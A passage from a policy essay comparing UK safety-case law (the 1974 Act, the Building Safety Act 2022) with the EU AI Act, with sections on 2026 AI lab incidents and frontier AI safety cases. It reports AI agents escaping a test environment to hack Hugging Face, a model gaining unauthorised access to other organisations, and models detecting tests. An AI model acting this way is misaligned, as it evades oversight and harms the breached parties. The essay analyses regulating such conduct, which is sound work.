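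Until then, ONR is the lead regulator for large projects that involve several regulators. The government also plans to merge ONR with the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The merged body would have wider statutory powers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.K. releases new plans to speed nuclear deployment* (2026).

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. In June the energy minister, Michael Shanks, told the Commons that the government would introduce it "when Parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026), but it had apparently not done so by early December. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, suggested that the bill might cover the Commission, the lead regulator, environmental assessments and risk management. The government did introduce a separate *Energy Independence Bill* (2026). Its 4 November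 version includes provisions on radioactive waste, but its long title does not mention the Commission.

ONR has been able to move faster. It has published revised guidance to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety cases, and set up a group to resolve disputes between regulators earlier. In July it began consulting on new versions of the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to a notice republished by nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

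ONR has also explained how its inspectors should use "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods they compare a company's plans with. In its new policy, ONR stresses that the law does not prescribe such practice. That could shorten some safety cases if companies become more willing to argue that a cheaper method is safe enough.

Progress elsewhere has been slower. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Departments had missed their own revised deadlines, and some clarifications, including one on the definition of risk, were more than 90 days late. The Environment Agency has warned that it will need enough nuclear experts to make the reforms while continuing its normal work.

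The Commission will probably need an Act, because it would have authority over regulators that Parliament set up under different laws. Ministers could not easily create it through nuclear regulations, which can be made only for nuclear safety, security and transport, not for the environment agencies' wider duties. But ONR can change its licence conditions without an Act or regulations. If it concluded that condition 23 was making companies write needlessly long safety cases, it could reword that condition in every licence.

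## When a new Act is written instead: high-rise buildings and AI

After a fatal fire in a London tower block, Parliament put a safety case duty for high-rise homes into a separate statute, the Building Safety Act 2022, rather than using the 1974 Act. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same choice. The European Union has written a new AI law that resembles the 1974 Act in some ways but has a narrower power to make later rules.

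### The Grenfell Tower fire and the Hackitt review

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people and injured more than 70 others, according to HSE. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of HSE, to review building regulations and fire safety. Her final report, *Building a Safer Future* (May 2018), recommended safety cases for high-rise homes.

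Hackitt wanted the people in charge of a building to take responsibility for its risks and demonstrate that it was safe throughout its life. She pointed to a 1975 decision that excluded building safety and consumer safety from HSE's remit. The remit had since grown, and she gave the example of gas safety in the home, which Parliament added to the 1974 Act's purposes in 1992. The original 1974 Act also dealt with building regulations separately, in Part III, which Parliament later moved into the Building Act 1984.

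Hackitt's proposals still drew on law made under section 15. Taylor Wessing's *Hackitt recommends new regulatory regime for high rise residential buildings* (2018) compared the new duties for clients, designers and contractors with HSE's use of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015, which ministers made under the 1974 Act. Under the proposals, a joint authority would also agree how often a new building's owner should review its safety case.

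### What the owner of a tower block must write

Part 4 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* covers occupied "higher-risk buildings" in England. These are, broadly, blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain two or more homes. The duties fall on the "accountable person", who could be a freeholder, a head lessee or a management company, according to Kennedys' *The Building Safety Act 2022*. If a building has several accountable persons, one of them is the principal accountable person.

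Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and of the structure failing, and take all reasonable steps to control them. Under section 85, the principal accountable person must then prepare a safety case report as soon as reasonably practicable after people move in, or after taking on the role if that is later. The report must contain the risk assessments and "a brief description of any steps taken". For example, if an assessment finds that smoke from a bin store could fill the only staircase, the report must include that assessment and briefly explain what the owner did about it, such as fitting new doors. After further assessments or steps, the principal accountable person must revise the report if they consider it necessary or appropriate.

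This is much less than an offshore operator has to write, and nobody has to accept the report before residents move in. The regulator calls in each building for assessment and decides whether to issue a building assessment certificate. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the regulator must be satisfied that the accountable person is meeting all its legal duties for the building. The government expected the regulator to call in existing buildings over five years, starting with the most dangerous. Residents can stay in their homes in the meantime, so the regime is closer to that for chemical sites than to that for oil platforms. The owner of a new block needs a completion certificate and registration before anyone moves in, but neither depends on the safety case report.

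The Act itself contains the duty to write the report, and ministers can make regulations about the report's content and form. They can also change the definition of a higher-risk building by regulations, and the *Building Safety Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* list additional procedures for some of those changes. The housing department's *Consultation on the new safety regime for occupied higher-risk buildings* (DLUHC, 2022) asked for views on much of the detail, including the principles for managing risks and how owners should store safety information. This division would probably please the Lords committees that want the main policy in an Act, since members could debate the safety case duty itself.

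### Why Parliament wrote a separate Act

Ministers could have asked Parliament for a short provision extending the 1974 Act's purposes to tower blocks and then made safety case regulations, as they had for railways. The fact that homes are not chiefly workplaces only partly explains why there is a separate Act. The 1974 Act already protects the public from the way a business runs its undertaking, and managing a block of flats is a business. In *Westminster City Council v Select Management* (1985), the Court of Appeal held that the lifts and electrical installations in the shared parts of a block were not domestic premises, so the Act protected the people who came to repair them.

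Cladding is harder to fit within the 1974 Act's purposes. A fire that starts in a resident's kitchen and spreads up the outside of the building may have little to do with anyone's work that day. A provision extending the Act's purposes could have covered such fires, just as the one for gas covers a resident lighting a cooker.

It also matters that the duties fall on owners. Section 15 does not limit ministers to regulating employers, so they could have regulated commercial landlords without great difficulty. But residents own and run some blocks through companies with unpaid directors and no staff. Unless the Act's purposes had been widened, such a company could have argued that the risks in its building did not come from anyone's work.

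The strongest reason for a new Act is that the government wanted to do many things that ministers could not do under section 15, such as rewriting leases and deciding who pays for new cladding. UK Parliament's *Building Safety Bill Explanatory Notes* (2022) describe a package that included a new regulator, checks on designs before construction, standards of competence for the industry and a permanent record of each building's safety information. The Act also gives residents rights to information and a way to complain. It lets a tribunal decide who is an accountable person, protects many leaseholders from repair bills and gives people longer to sue over defective homes.

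The government therefore needed a large bill anyway, and adding the safety case duty to it took little extra time. This explains the new Act, but Parliament could still have left the duty to regulations under section 15, as it did for offshore installations. Devolution may have been a reason not to, because the 1974 Act covers Great Britain, while housing and building standards are largely matters for the Welsh and Scottish governments.

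Because the Act was separate, its drafters had to provide inspectors' powers, compliance notices and offences that section 15 regulations would have inherited. The Act also did not settle who should be the regulator in the long run. In 2022 the Building Safety Regulator was part of HSE and reported to the housing secretary, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Building Safety Act*. On 27 January 2026 ministers used regulations made under a 2023 Act to move it into a separate body under the housing ministry. Before the move, the regulator had struggled with its workload, and many decisions on whether construction of a new block could begin took far longer than the 12 weeks the rules allowed.

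### How later rules can change the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is closer to an Act of Parliament than to a statutory instrument, although it is formally a "regulation". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both had to approve it. In July 2026 they amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The comparisons with the 1974 Act below are inferences from the wording of the two laws.

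The 1974 Act's general purposes are all about safety and health. Article 1 of the AI Act has more mixed aims, including improving the internal market, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, supporting innovation, and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims do less to limit later rules than the 1974 Act's purposes do, because the AI Act has no single power as broad as section 15. Instead, it gives the European Commission, the Union's executive, a series of narrow powers to make "delegated acts", which can supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts.

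Article 7, for example, lets the Commission add uses to a list of high-risk AI systems. Each new use must belong to an area already on the list, such as employment or education, and must be at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission could perhaps add chatbots that explain lessons to schoolchildren, if it found them risky enough, but it could not add AI that runs a biology laboratory if no listed area covers that work. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not reduce overall protection. The July amendments postponed the main requirements for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

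Article 51 concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Further training counts towards this total. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to train it further, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks.

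The Commission must change this threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In this respect it is like the tonnages in the schedule to the chemical sites regulations. But it is less decisive than they are, because a company can argue that its model is exceptionally safe for its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable.

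Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They do not need a regulator's acceptance before release. Neither Article 7 nor Article 51 would let the Commission add that requirement, so adding it would probably take new legislation. A British minister, by contrast, can require acceptance through regulations if doing so serves one of the 1974 Act's purposes.

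Codes of practice have a similar role in both systems. A developer can rely on a code to show that it complies with the AI Act. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission used to be able to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union. The July amendments removed this power from Article 56, on the ground that the codes had limited legal effect and did not need that kind of approval.

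Article 97 gives legislators more control over delegated acts than Parliament has over section 15 regulations. A delegated act can take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period to six. Regulations under the 1974 Act can come into force before Parliament's 40 days are up. The Commission's powers last five years at a time and renew automatically unless either institution objects, and either can revoke them at any time. Section 15 has no expiry date. But the European Parliament and the Council, like the two Houses, cannot amend the text before them.

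When a use is added to the AI Act's high-risk list, the Act's existing duties and penalties apply to it, much as existing inspectors and offences cover new regulations made under section 15 of the 1974 Act. The July amendments made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and impose fines. But it can enter only premises in the Union, and the leading American companies do much of their research elsewhere.

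*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) criticised the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation", which makes the law less stable. Companies do need to know what rules to plan for, but narrower delegated powers would not have prevented the postponement of the high-risk requirements, because it was made through full legislation rather than a delegated act. The Robens committee worried instead that safety law would stay the same for decades while industry changed.

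### Whether the AI Act covers tests that go wrong

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin was relaying a Euronews report, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Euronews also questioned whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

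Some lawyers think two exemptions put the tests out of the Commission's reach. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A legal commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), similarly argued that the law's main duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which leaves a gap for unreleased models.

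Others read the law more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argued that companies cannot assume a model is exempt because they keep it in-house. She noted that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already set out four ways to bring internal use within Article 2, and the objections to them. The law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, thought purely internal models were generally outside the Act, but only if they were not essential to providing a product or service and did not affect individuals' rights.

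The companies' reading seems stronger for a genuine test of a model that nobody is using yet. It seems weaker if staff already used the same model for ordinary work, because the company may then have put it into service. The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". But that phrase most naturally describes a trial someone meant to run in the outside world, and the companies would say their agents were not supposed to reach it.

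Even if the EU AI Act applies, it may not require companies to report every escape. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent that broke into a company's network and did no lasting damage might not qualify, although regulators would learn a lot from the incident.

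On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The 1974 Act would avoid the argument about release dates because its duties depend on work, not on the sale of a product. It applies to a laboratory during an experiment that endangers the neighbours. The Act would have a different gap because its purposes concern people's health and safety, so it would not cover a hack that exposed private data but injured nobody.

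### British powers that could reach AI

Ministers could perhaps use section 15 as it stands to require safety cases from AI developers in Britain. If a company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger to the public arguably comes from the work of the people who built the model. The regulations would not cover a model that a company trained in California and offered to British users online. Ministers would need an extending provision or a separate Act to cover hacking, fraud and damage to elections.

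The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers another broad power to make regulations, either to reduce the risks that products present or to ensure that products work efficiently or measure accurately. The Act concerns tangible products, so it could support rules on the software in a domestic robot, but probably not on a chatbot that people use through a website.

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee criticised the bill as skeleton legislation that left ministers to write almost all of product safety law. The government replied that product rules are technical and change often, and it added a duty to consult. Under the 2025 Act, regulations that create criminal offences need a vote in both Houses, a stricter requirement than in section 15 of the 1974 Act. The committee's criticism still has more force against the 2025 Act, because the 1974 Act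 contains general duties that apply without any regulations.

| | 1974 Act | Building Safety Act 2022 | EU AI Act | Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Safety and health, with later additions | Safety and standards of buildings | Internal market, uptake of AI, safety and rights | Safe, efficient and accurate products |
| What later rules can change | Almost anything within the purposes, including listed older Acts | Contents of safety case reports and the buildings covered | Lists of uses, thresholds and technical annexes | Most requirements for products |
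| Who proposes and checks them | HSE usually proposes, and either House can annul | The regulator can propose, and ministers make the regulations | The Commission writes them, and the European Parliament or Council can block them | Ministers write them after consultation, and some need a vote in both Houses |
| Enforcement | Inherited from the Act | Set out in the Act | Inherited from the Act | Largely left to the regulations |

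In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would have required ministers to create an AI Authority by regulations. The bill left much of the detail to ministers, so it would probably have met the same objections as the product bill.

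### Whether the 1974 model would suit AI

In *Online harm reduction* (2019), Lorna Woods and William Perrin used the 1974 Act as a model for a proposed duty of care on social media companies, enforced by a regulator. They thought a general duty would last longer than detailed rules about particular services. The same argument applies to AI, where a rule about today's models could soon be out of date.

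Marie Buhl and colleagues argued more directly for safety cases in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They thought safety cases could help companies and governments decide whether a model was safe enough, and cited their use in aviation and nuclear power. The developer usually knows the most about its model, so it makes sense for the developer to write the argument and for someone else to look for flaws. A safety case can also cover training and internal tests, which a check just before release would miss.

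Some companies have started using safety cases without waiting for a law. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's use of them and its reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These are voluntary commitments that the company can change. An oil platform cannot lawfully start production until a regulator has accepted its safety case, but no statute sets the same condition for releasing a model.

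One objection is that the methods are not ready. An offshore engineer can calculate how long a steel wall will withstand a fire and check the answer in a furnace. No comparable calculation exists for whether an AI model will follow instructions in a situation its developers never tested, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Buhl and colleagues accepted that safety cases needed more work before they could substantially inform decisions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce safety cases offering high assurance if very powerful AI arrived within a few years.

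This is a serious objection to treating an accepted safety case as proof of safety. It is a less persuasive reason not to ask for one, because the regulator learns something important when a developer cannot explain why its model is safe. It is difficult to decide whether the developer should then be allowed to release the model. An acceptance regime would stop the release, while a regime like the one for chemical sites would usually let it go ahead.

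AI also has a shorter record of accidents than the older industries. Regulators drafting the offshore regulations could study Piper Alpha, decades of fires and leaks, and the chemical industry's experience. The incidents of 2026 have weakened this objection, since they showed how agents get out of test environments. But those incidents may not reveal much about more capable models. Regulators would learn more if companies had to report near misses as well as serious harm.

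The shortage of expert inspectors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. HSE more than doubled its offshore division in its first year, but it could recruit from an established engineering profession. An AI regulator would compete with some of the richest companies in the world for a small number of specialists. The July amendments require the Union to give the AI Office adequate resources and let the Office appoint outside experts, although many of those experts will have worked for the companies they assess. When a law makes companies wait for approval before the regulator has enough qualified people to give it, approvals can be delayed, as happened at the Building Safety Regulator.
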